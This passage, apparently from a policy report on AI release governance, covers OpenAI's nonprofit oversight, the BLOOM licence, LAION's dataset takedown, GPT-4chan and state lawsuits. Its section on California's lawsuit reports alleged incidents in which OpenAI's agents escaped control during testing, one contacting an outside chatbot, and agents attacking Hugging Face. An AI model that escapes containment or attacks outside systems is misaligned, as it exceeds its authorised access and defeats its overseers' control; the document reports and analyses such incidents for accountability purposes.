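OpenAI's *Our structure* defends shared board membership as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. Two separate boards could give managers conflicting instructions, and Foundation directors with no role in the company might hear about products too late, as Toner said she did. On paper, directors also have the same duty on both boards when safety is involved.

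Kolter and Christiano's positions weaken part of this argument. As observers, they can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. Other Foundation directors could do the same, which would keep them informed without making them responsible for the company's commercial success. Coordination would be harder, but the SSC's power to halt a release already settles the most dangerous kind of conflict.

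Critics also worry about outside business interests. Two directors joined both boards in July: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's website features both firms as customers. This connection gives the two directors interests beyond the mission, but it does not show how either would vote. A customer might want a new model quickly, though a bank also has good reason to avoid an unreliable one.

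Lack of time may be a more serious limitation, because the SSC's members are part-time and, as the critics point out, appear to have no staff of their own. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), or about 40 for each committee member if it has five. The Foundation is entitled to support from the company, including access to its employees, but those employees report to the managers the committee supervises.

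Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain considers this a sign that the leadership has lost sight of the Foundation's oversight role. That may be too harsh, because Taylor was answering a lawyer's question about staff for safety research, which the Foundation does not have to conduct. When he announced Christiano's appointment, Taylor said that Christiano's expertise would strengthen the board's oversight. The Foundation added that it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions. Hiring a few technical staff who answered only to the SSC would answer the critics more convincingly.

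Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who later helped write Not For Private Gain's criticisms, said in 2025 that the new commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, but could also amount to only words on paper. The two formal delays are some evidence that the commitments are more than that, but OpenAI has disclosed too little about the delays to resolve his doubt.

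### Dismissing executives since 2025

The Foundation has more explicit rights over the company than an ordinary shareholder. It alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain's *November update* notes that the Foundation's right to remove directors is not exclusive, so others may also be able to remove them. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

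These rights provide a lawful way to remove a chief executive. The company's board could dismiss him, and if its directors refused, the Foundation could replace them. But nine people, including Altman, sit on both boards. Kolter and Christiano would need the support of at least four other directors to win a vote on the Foundation's board. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, only D'Angelo is still on the board, according to Inside Philanthropy.

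A board vote to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive would not necessarily settle the matter, as the board found in 2023. After the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft owned about 27% of the company, the Foundation 26%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The shareholders other than the Foundation therefore owned nearly three quarters of the company but could not appoint its directors. If they opposed a dismissal, their money and labour would still give them influence, because the new rules do not oblige staff to stay or prevent a rival from hiring them.

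The board can reduce this risk by using its other powers first. If it delays a release, it keeps the chief executive in place and asks staff to improve the model, which gives them less reason to leave. If managers refused to comply, the directors could cite that refusal, which would be easier to explain than a general loss of trust. They would still need a successor whom staff would follow.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, is a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds shares with no economic value that give it the right to elect a growing part of the seven-member board, and eventually a majority. The trust's powers listed in UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which relays a report in *Fortune*, do not include approving, delaying or halting a release. Trustees who opposed a release would apparently have to rely on the directors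 they had elected, which would be slower and less certain than the SSC's power to stop one. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was about to start trading on the Nasdaq. Critics quoted by *Fortune* had already complained that the trust could limit public shareholders' influence.

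## Licences and withdrawal after a model is released

A board can delay a model's release or dismiss the executives who want to release it, but neither step affects weights that people have already downloaded. The publisher can still take legal action against people who break its licence, and it can take down the official copy so that fewer people get the files in future. The company that hosts the files can also remove them without the publisher's agreement.

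### What the BLOOM licence allows and forbids

The full text of the responsible AI licence (RAIL) that BigScience chose for BLOOM is in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022), part of a public catalogue of licences. Anyone may copy, modify, host and redistribute BLOOM without paying. The permission is permanent and irrevocable, so BigScience cannot change its mind about a user who keeps to the terms. In return, users accept 13 restrictions:

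| Subject | What users agree not to do |
|---|---|
| Crime and abuse | Break any applicable law; exploit or harm minors |
| Deception | Spread verifiably false information in order to harm others; impersonate people; publish text without saying that a machine generated it |
| Harm to individuals | Defame or harass people; spread personal information that could be used to harm someone; exploit a group's vulnerabilities to manipulate its members harmfully |
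| Discrimination | Discriminate against people because of legally protected characteristics, or harm them because of their behaviour or personality |
| High-stakes decisions | Give medical advice or interpret medical results; make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights; produce information for use in justice, policing, immigration or asylum |

Some of these restrictions depend on the user's purpose. A false statement breaks the licence only if the user means to harm someone with it. The ban on medical advice has no such condition, so it applies even to a hospital that uses the model carefully. The list doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, so using BLOOM for either would usually breach only the general rule against breaking the law.

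BigScience first considered a non-commercial licence. Jernite and colleagues explain that participants found commercial use hard to define and often less relevant to the risk of harm than other features of an application. For example, a free propaganda bot can do more damage than a paid translation service.

The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse of the model "remotely or otherwise", though this has little practical effect on downloaded copies. It requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. According to the RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group that promotes these licences, BigScience wrote this requirement for emergencies in which a serious fault made an old version dangerous. Some developers worried that it would force them to pay for every update, even a worse one. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, removed the requirement from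 a later variant, OpenRAIL++-M.

### Passing the restrictions on

Anyone who shares BLOOM or a modified version of it must give recipients a copy of the licence and an agreement that requires them to follow the same restrictions. Offering the model through a website counts as sharing. These duties also apply to a new model trained to imitate BLOOM's output. A company can build a chatbot on BLOOM and charge for it, but its customers must accept the 13 restrictions too.

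Developers often ignore the duty to pass on a licence's restrictions. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licences from models to the software projects that used them. Only 0.4% of projects using models with licences written for machine learning kept a licence of that kind, while 91.9% of projects using permissively licensed models stayed permissive. Some of these mismatches are lawful, because an application's own code can have a different licence from the model it calls. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found the same shift from restrictive to permissive licences between models and their modified versions, where the duty applies more clearly.

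The main effect of a missing restriction is that the next user may never learn that BigScience prohibited any uses of the model. The omission doesn't prove that anyone has misused it.

### Who could sue

BigScience was never a legal entity, so the licence is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience". It defines the licensor as the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorised, including anyone who may have rights in the model or distributes it. Hugging Face, which hosts BLOOM and employed several of the organisers, probably fits this description best. The RAIL Initiative lists BigScience as governing the licence through two of its working groups, but control over the licence's wording does not establish who owns the model.

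Suppose a contractor used BLOOM to screen asylum claims, which the licence forbids. Hugging Face would first have to find out, which could be hard because the contractor could run the model on its own computers. It would then need a legal basis for enforcing the licence. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, note that copyright requires a human author and might not protect model weights, though courts have not settled the question. Without copyright, Hugging Face would have to show that the contractor had agreed to a contract. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had proper notice of them.

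It is even less clear who can or must enforce the licence once another company has modified the model. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a lawyer's analysis of BigScience's follow-up licence, Mitchell (2023) imagines that a company improves a BigScience model and someone uses the new version to harass him online. He could not tell from the licence whether he or BigScience could sue, or whether the company had to. The company must include the licence's restrictions as "an enforceable provision", but it may not have to enforce them. Mitchell suggests that a stronger licence could let victims sue and require developers to report suspected violations to the original model's makers.

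The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* leaves enforcement to the licensor's discretion and says the restrictions deter misuse even if nobody enforces them. Mitchell agrees that a credible legal threat can work well against people who read licences and have something to lose. But a threat is less credible when it is unclear who would carry it out. No lawsuit over BLOOM is publicly known, and The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’*, part of a handbook for researchers, notes that there is no case law on licences of this type.

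### Objections to use restrictions

One objection is that the rules also restrict harmless or valuable work. When BigScience invited comments in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher in linguistic steganography replied. This field studies how to hide secret messages inside ordinary-looking text, for example to get around censorship. The licence requires every generated text to carry a notice that a machine wrote it, which would make hidden messages useless. The researcher feared that the clause would threaten the whole field if other models' licences included it. BigScience promised to discuss the point.

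The RAIL Initiative generally advises people with a harmless use to ask the licensor for an exception. That works for a company's model, but for BLOOM the researcher would have to find someone entitled to speak for all the participants, most of whom had moved on when the project ended. Dropping a troublesome clause is simpler, and the version of the licence written for the image model Stable Diffusion left this one out.

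Others object to use restrictions in principle. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, says people must be able to use an open system for any purpose without asking permission. It found that BLOOM and BigCode's StarCoder2 would meet its definition of open-source AI if their licences changed, and that EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo already met it. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation went further and called RAILs "nonfree and unethical", as reported in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

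The RAIL Initiative acknowledges that RAIL licences are not open-source licences, and tells developers to choose an open-source one if it suits them better. It still calls them "open" because they allow free reuse and modification outside the restricted cases. BigScience argues, in the OECD's *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, that making something open does not ensure that people will use it responsibly.

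The disagreement over definitions matters less for safety than whether the restrictions change anyone's behaviour. The licence is likely to restrain careful users more than dangerous ones, because a hospital or public agency with a legal department may well avoid a forbidden use, while an anonymous harasser probably won't.

### Which projects still use them

Use restrictions remain common, mostly because of large companies. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, nearly 650,000 of which had a licence. About 12% of those licences restricted how people could use the model, and 61.5% were ordinary open-source licences. The 12% includes Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models, whose terms differ from BigScience's in other ways.

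Chae and colleagues found that 17.8% of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 had custom licences with use rules, a group that includes RAILs, and another 61.4% had permissive licences. BLOOM and BigCode's models still have RAILs, and smaller projects still adopt new ones. An online tool that McDuff and colleagues launched in March 2024 produced 308 customised licences in 14 months, for projects in areas such as shipping, medical analysis and self-driving cars.

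Several of the people who wrote this study also helped create RAILs, so they have an interest in the licences' success. But they describe tools for checking whether users obey the restrictions as "severely lacking". A small volunteer group is especially unlikely to learn that someone has broken its licence.

### LAION takes down a dataset

LAION, a German nonprofit association, publishes datasets for training AI models. The best known is LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, with a caption for each. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

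The researchers, led by David Thiel, found the abuse images in LAION-5B by hashing, which turns an image file into a short code. Child protection organisations keep lists of codes for known abuse images, so researchers can look for matches without viewing the pictures. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reported more than 1,000 such images. Data Phoenix counted more than 1,008 links to confirmed or likely abuse material. The true number was probably higher, because the team had checked only part of the dataset and hashing mainly finds images already known to investigators.

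LAION took its datasets offline "in an abundance of caution", according to a statement quoted by Fortune (2023). LAION issued the statement as an association and did not identify who made the decision. Under German law the board represents a registered association, so it would normally have had the authority, but the statement does not show whether the board met, consulted members or approved what the technical team had already done.

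LAION withdrew LAION-5B quickly once the study was public, but it had earlier warnings. It had used its own filters to remove illegal content before publishing the dataset, and 404 Media found public chat messages in which LAION's leaders had discussed whether abuse images were getting into their data. Their suspicion was apparently not enough to make them withdraw the dataset before outsiders counted the images.

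Repairing the dataset took just over eight months. LAION (2024) published the new version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after working with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Center for Child Protection and the Stanford team. These partners supplied lists of known links and image codes. LAION removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. That is more than twice the number in the Stanford study, but only about one in every 2.6 million links in the dataset. LAION describes Re-LAION-5B as clean of *known* links to suspected abuse material, which is the most this method can establish.

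### Copies and models already made

Taking down the list did not remove images that people had already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had the full dataset also had abuse material, unless they had taken extraordinary steps to avoid it. Those people had a legal problem as well as an ethical one. LAION could offer them a cleaned list, but it could not delete their files or make them switch.

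Developers had also trained models, including Stable Diffusion, on the data. Removing a link from a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from the image. The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B "where feasible". PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) relays a report that the company Runway had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. The article does not give Runway's reason, so the removal may have been unrelated to the recommendation. It came about eight months after the Stanford report, and LAION had no power to order it.

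Modified versions make withdrawal harder still. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face were of models at least two modifications away from an original. Someone using one of these may not know which model it came from, and so may not realise that a warning about the original is relevant to them.

### Hugging Face and GPT-4chan

A hosting platform can withdraw a model that its maker wants to keep online. In June 2022 Kilcher published GPT-4chan, a version of EleutherAI's GPT-J that he had fine-tuned on several years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" message board, which is notorious for racism. He had also let bots running the model post thousands of messages there without telling the board's users.

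Hugging Face first left the model available for download but switched off the feature that let visitors try it on the page. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly criticised the experiment and said the company had debated internally what to do. Hugging Face then restricted downloads and finally disabled access. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times.

EleutherAI had no formal part in this decision, although GPT-4chan was built on its model GPT-J. It had published GPT-J under a permissive licence, so Kilcher had not broken any terms that EleutherAI could enforce. If GPT-J had carried a RAIL, EleutherAI could have complained to the platform that he was breaking the licence. The RAIL Initiative recommends this route, and says that outsiders who notice a violation can report it to the platform too. A complaint is much cheaper than a lawsuit and can produce a result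 within days, but it only works for copies on that platform, and the platform decides whether it is justified.

Hugging Face could act without a complaint from EleutherAI. The company sets its own rules for what it will host and can change them, so a volunteer group that relies on it for emergency removals depends on managers it did not choose. In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the platform open, according to The Next Web. Nvidia sells the processors on which people run open models. That business gives it a commercial reason to keep popular models available but also a reason to avoid scandals, so the purchase's effect on removals is hard to predict.

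### What to settle before release

A group should first decide who may take the model down. As with switching off a hosted model, any one of several named people should be able to do this, but putting the model back up should need wider agreement. At least two of the named people need access to the hosting account. If the group is not a legal entity, it also needs an organisation that will hold any rights in the model, be named in the licence as the licensor, and outlast the project.

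A temporary removal can rest on weaker evidence than a permanent one. LAION could reasonably have paused downloads when its leaders first suspected a problem, then asked a child protection organisation to check a sample. Its volunteers could not safely have checked the images themselves, because viewing or storing them may be a crime. A group can name outside experts in advance for dangers that its own members can't investigate. It can also set a deadline for restoring the model or explaining why it hasn't.

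Quick decisions on withdrawal matter most for popular models. Users download gpt-oss-120b over 3 million times a month, so a committee that took a week to meet would allow about 700,000 more downloads, though many would be repeats by the same users. A week's delay might add only a handful for an obscure model.

Somebody must also warn the people who already have copies, since only they can stop using them. A group that allows anonymous downloads has no contact list and can only post a notice on the model's page. Requiring users to register an email address first would let the group warn them directly, but would make downloading somewhat less private and convenient. The group should identify the faulty version, explain the danger and say whether a safer replacement exists. It should also ask anyone who has published a modified version to warn their own users, because the group will not know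 who those users are.

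## Who can hold the decision-makers to account

When a model causes harm, someone needs to be able to find out who approved it and, if necessary, replace them. In a cooperative, the members can do this. In an American nonprofit without voting members, the job falls mainly to the state attorney general, who supervises charities. Donors, volunteers and the public rarely have a legal right to intervene, so they mostly rely on publicity or on threatening to leave.

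### Rights under each legal form

The table shows the usual position, though bylaws and local law can change it.

| Legal form | Who can demand information | Who can sue over how it is run | Who can remove the decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unincorporated group | Usually nobody | Rarely anyone, unless there is a contract or shared property | Nobody by formal right |
| American nonprofit without voting members | The attorney general; anyone can read its tax return | The attorney general, and sometimes a director | The board, or a court in serious cases |
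| Membership association | Members | Members, within limits | Members |
| Cooperative | Members | Members, within limits | Members |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) under a nonprofit | The nonprofit and other shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The nonprofit, and sometimes other shareholders |

People harmed by a model may also be able to sue for their losses, whatever the developer's legal form. If the developer is an unincorporated group, they may have to sue individual volunteers. Such a case is about compensation, and the court would not normally decide who should run the organisation.

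Charities have beneficiaries instead of owners, and American law generally leaves it to the attorney general to represent them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. If every beneficiary could sue, anyone who disliked one of its decisions could take it to court. Donors normally give up control of their money unless they attach conditions to the gift. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, got his case against it to trial, but few donors could afford to do the same.

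This arrangement leaves much of the oversight to the attorney general's office, which has many charities to supervise. Courts also tend to defer to directors who acted honestly and took reasonable care, so after a harmful release an attorney general would usually need evidence that the directors had ignored a known danger or put private interests first. EleutherAI is a charity in Washington, DC, so its volunteers could complain to the attorney general there but could not force an investigation.

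Members have more direct powers. Debian's developers can vote to recall their project leader or to override a decision by the leader or a delegate. LAION is a German association, and a tenth of such an association's members can normally demand a general meeting. READ-COOP's members can dismiss its directors. But someone harmed by one of these organisations' models would have none of these rights unless they were a member.

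### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

In December 2024 the California attorney general's office wrote to OpenAI to ask how its planned restructuring would affect the nonprofit's assets. The office relied on its duty to protect charitable property and gave the company about a month to reply, according to KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). An ordinary donor or volunteer who asked the same questions could not have expected an answer.

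The review ended with the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which is dated 27 October 2025. Delaware obtained similar commitments. These are the parts of the California agreement that do most to let outsiders supervise OpenAI:

| Subject | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|
| Public reports | Publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission |
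| Meetings | Make senior company staff available to the attorney general every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's board committees twice a year |
| Notice | Give 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new company mission, a material cut in its special share rights, or a headquarters outside California |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Give the attorney general the contract behind its approval right, and advance notice of material changes to its authority |
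| Resources | Provide the Foundation, without charge, with the staff, technology and services it reasonably requires |

OpenAI must notify California's attorney general of changes in who controls it, but not of model releases. It could publish the weights of a dangerous model without giving notice first, and the attorney general might learn of it at the next quarterly meeting.

The 21 days also give the attorney general time to object, but no power to veto a change. To stop one, the office would probably have to persuade a court. It can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and the 21 days do not begin until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts.

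California should know exactly when a release needs the SSC's consent, since OpenAI had to hand over the unpublished contract promptly.

The company has promised the Foundation resources and cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. If they disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. But the Foundation has to ask for the resources, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be asking for staff to check decisions they share responsibility for.

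### What happens after a breach

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fine or automatic consequence for breaking a promise. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to publish a missing report or provide staff. OpenAI cannot end the agreement on its own, because both sides must consent in writing.

California's attorney general decided not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring on the condition that the information OpenAI had provided was accurate and complete, and reserved the office's other rights. If OpenAI had misled the office, the attorney general could try to reopen the matter, but reversing the restructuring would be much harder now that investors hold shares in the new company.

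Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, so a volunteer, a customer or a rival company would struggle to enforce it, even if a breach were obvious.

The attorneys general can also act on grounds outside the memorandum. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), they could in principle intervene if the SSC let a dangerous model go ahead for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission. A commercial motive would be difficult to prove, because directors rarely record that they ignored a danger to make money, and they could say that they had judged the risk to be small.

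Not For Private Gain reports that shareholders can remove company directors with two thirds of their votes, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. They could use this power to dismiss directors they considered too cautious, although the Foundation would choose the replacements. The Foundation holds 26% of the shares, so if votes followed shareholdings, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares to remove a director without its support (66.7 ÷ 74).

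Delaware law also lets shareholders sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its public purpose, but in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares between them. The restructuring valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, so 2% was then worth about $10 billion. Few people with that much invested would sue to slow a product down. Once a company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. If OpenAI goes public, as it reportedly plans to do by 2027, many more shareholders could sue.

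### How critics rated the first year

The campaign Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated five as met, one as partly met and eight as "presumed compliant", meaning it knew of no breach but often could not check. For example, nobody outside has published when OpenAI's executives met the attorneys general or what they discussed. The campaign could not judge three others, two of which were not yet due.

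It rated the remaining three "potentially noncompliant". One of these is the rule that the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. As evidence, the campaign cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. These show that OpenAI's controls failed, but not what its directors had considered.

The company also has a duty to provide the Foundation with resources. The campaign pointed to the Foundation's apparent lack of oversight staff and its lack of a chief executive. If the Foundation asked for help and the company refused, that would be a breach. If the Foundation never asked, the company may have kept its promise, and the fault would lie with the Foundation's directors. Nothing public shows which happened.

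The last is the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but the campaign argues that most of the others have business ties that could affect their judgement. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by another group of critics, gives the example of a $20 billion contract that OpenAI made with the chip company Cerebras about two months after signing the California agreement. Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras.

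D'Angelo was one of the SSC's original members. Anyone who owns part of a chip supplier has a financial reason to want OpenAI to train and run more models. That does not prove that he voted for a release for this reason, and he may have taken no part in approving the contract. But the memorandum lets the company's board decide which directors are independent, and outsiders cannot easily check its decisions.

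The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. That is a fair judgment of the Foundation's board, given how many of its members still sit on the company's board.

Its criticism of OpenAI's safety record is less careful. It accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission as part of the restructuring. The evidence is OpenAI's 2024 tax return, released in November 2025, whose mission summary no longer included the word "safely" (Fortune, 2026). The change is notable, but under the memorandum the binding mission is the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no change to the mission since the restructuring.

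The website also claims that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams "since" then, but by its own account the closures were spread over about two years. At least two teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024. OpenAI denies disbanding a third, the preparedness team.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply. Its public updates on the Foundation concentrate on grants, which don't show whether the Foundation supervises releases. OpenAI expects the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over a year in areas such as curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Not For Private Gain calculates that this is less than 1% of the value of the Foundation's stake.

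A harsher view is that legal structure makes little difference. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic and argues that all three ultimately put money ahead of mission when the two conflict. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against such a general claim. It is weaker evidence that the nonprofit made the difference, because an ordinary company might also withhold a product that did not follow instructions.

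### The annual report on the mission

OpenAI's first annual report could answer several of these criticisms, but there was still no sign of it in late November 2026. The memorandum sets no publication date, but if the year began with the restructuring, the report was due in late October. OpenAI might argue that it has longer, for instance because the report should cover a full financial year.

OpenAI's promise of an annual public report goes further than Delaware's PBC law, which requires only a statement to shareholders every two years. The promise is still vague, because OpenAI must show progress toward its mission but does not have to mention the SSC. As The Fletcher School points out, a PBC's board also decides how to weigh the interests it must consider. A report about medical research and free access to ChatGPT might therefore satisfy the promise.

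Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to cover eight topics, and four of them concern the committee:

- which decisions count as "safety and security";
- when the committee has delayed a model or required safeguards;
- what staff, money and technology it has;
- how managers told it about safety incidents.

The public learned about the committee's two formal delays through Musk's lawsuit, not through the reports and meetings that the attorneys general negotiated.

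### The state and federal inquiries

California's inquiry has led to a lawsuit. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. About a month later he served a subpoena demanding information about OpenAI's wider security risks, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued both the Foundation and the company.

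California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without adequate safeguards despite knowing they were dangerous, and misled the public about its precautions. It also says that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by the time he sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that it attacked anyone, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

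In one alleged incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a person intervened. If this account is right, the remaining problem was making sure that someone acted on the danger once it was detected.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI had promised in the memorandum to give his office timely information about its operations. If an attorney general with subpoena powers struggled to get answers, a volunteer or part-time director would probably find it harder.

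OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had been open about the incident and would keep working with the attorney general. Other developers have reported similar incidents, but that does not address the charge that OpenAI withheld information.

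The case rests on public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which could also apply to a company with no charitable mission. Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the two defendants would owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it is suing over, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*.

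An injunction, a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, would matter most because it would let a judge stop some of the company's work before release. The memorandum does not give a judge that power.

Several other inquiries are open:

| Who | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Whether leading AI companies put consumers at risk | Demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026 |
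| House Oversight Committee | Altman and OpenAI | Opened an investigation |
| 15 states, led by Iowa | The Hugging Face attack | Asked OpenAI for information |
| Ten state attorneys general | Altman's business interests | Asked the federal securities regulator to examine them before OpenAI sells shares to the public |
| At least eight states | Harm to ChatGPT users | Sued OpenAI |

The *OpenAI Report Card* lists the federal demands, the House investigation and the letter about Altman, while CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports Iowa's request. None of these inquiries is mainly about who approved a particular model, but investigators could find that out by asking for board papers and internal recommendations.

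### Leaving, objecting and refusing to work

Volunteer groups rarely attract this kind of official attention, so their leaders answer mainly to the people who do the work. Volunteers who are unhappy with a group can leave it or try to change it from within. The economist Albert Hirschman called these choices exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

Hirschman argued that leaving and complaining affect each other. Leaders take a complaint more seriously if the person making it could leave. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty helps by keeping them there long enough to argue.

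Volunteers can easily leave an online group, so those who disagree with a decision may leave instead of trying to change it. Connor Leahy's later policy of withholding models at Conjecture, for example, did not bind EleutherAI. A volunteer who resigns in protest at a planned release may make it more likely, because one fewer person remains in the group to object.

A threat to resign works best before training, especially if it comes from someone with rare skills. A group that loses its only expert in training large models may have to stop. Once the model exists, the others can upload it without that person.

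Unhappy contributors can also copy a project and continue it under another name, which programmers call forking. In 2010, OpenOffice developers created LibreOffice this way because they distrusted the company that had acquired OpenOffice. People could do the same with Ai2's fully open OLMo models, but they would need their own computing power to train a new version.

Forking only helps people who want a project to be more open or more active. They can take the public code and release a model themselves. Members who find the group too reckless can start a safer project, but that doesn't stop the original group from publishing its weights. Forking therefore tends to strengthen the unilateralist's curse.

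Refusing to work can be more effective where an organisation needs its contributors every day, as Wikimedia found when editors objected to AI summaries. OpenAI's employees had the same kind of power in 2023, when they threatened to quit unless Altman returned. Both groups made their leaders answer to contributors, whose wishes may not match the public's interest in safety. At OpenAI, the staff overruled directors whose legal duty was to the mission.

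### Funders and providers of computing power

A supplier of money or computers can stop a project more easily than most of its members can. If Google or CoreWeave had withdrawn early from EleutherAI's projects, or the French supercomputing centre from BigScience, the volunteers would have had to find another supplier or give up.

These suppliers answer to their own shareholders or governments, and volunteers cannot vote them out. They may also favour release over caution. CoreWeave's deal, for example, committed EleutherAI to publishing the weights, and public funders may want a visible result for taxpayers' money.

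A supplier loses most of its power once training ends and the group copies the finished model elsewhere. A funder that cares about safety would have to set its conditions before then, for example by making the last part of a grant depend on an outside team testing the model. It should also publish those conditions, so that volunteers know before they join who else can affect the release.

### Staff who report concerns

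These checks can work only if people outside the organisation learn about a problem. Employees often see it first, and the law protects some of them from punishment for reporting it. In California, employers generally may not retaliate against an employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or to a manager.

That protection is less useful when a dangerous decision is legal. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers some of these cases. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the developer has broken no rule. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

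SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to update their officers and directors on it every quarter. This could help a board that depends on managers for information. But a quarterly update would be too slow for a launch a week away, and the law does not specifically require OpenAI to inform the SSC.

SB 53 may not protect an engineer who works outside the safety teams. It also does not list journalists or outside researchers among the people an employee can safely report to. The law might therefore have given little help to the three OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs after working with outside investigators, if the company's stated reason, improper sharing of information, was the real one.

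American whistleblower laws mostly don't cover volunteers, because these laws protect employment. A group can still punish a volunteer by removing them from its server, cutting off their access to computers or leaving their name off a paper. Anyone can send information to an attorney general, and Bonta's office has invited people to do so, though without promising to protect them.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further by protecting volunteers and unpaid trainees who report a breach they learned of through their work. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. An anonymous member of an online chat server might not count as a volunteer under the directive. BigScience's French and other European participants would have had a better chance of qualifying, particularly those who took part through a university.

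### Laws that miss smaller developers

SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold, but its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose a "systemic risk", which is presumed only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

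A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and trained on 366 billion tokens, so it needed about 3.9 × 10²³ calculations. The same estimate for other models gives:

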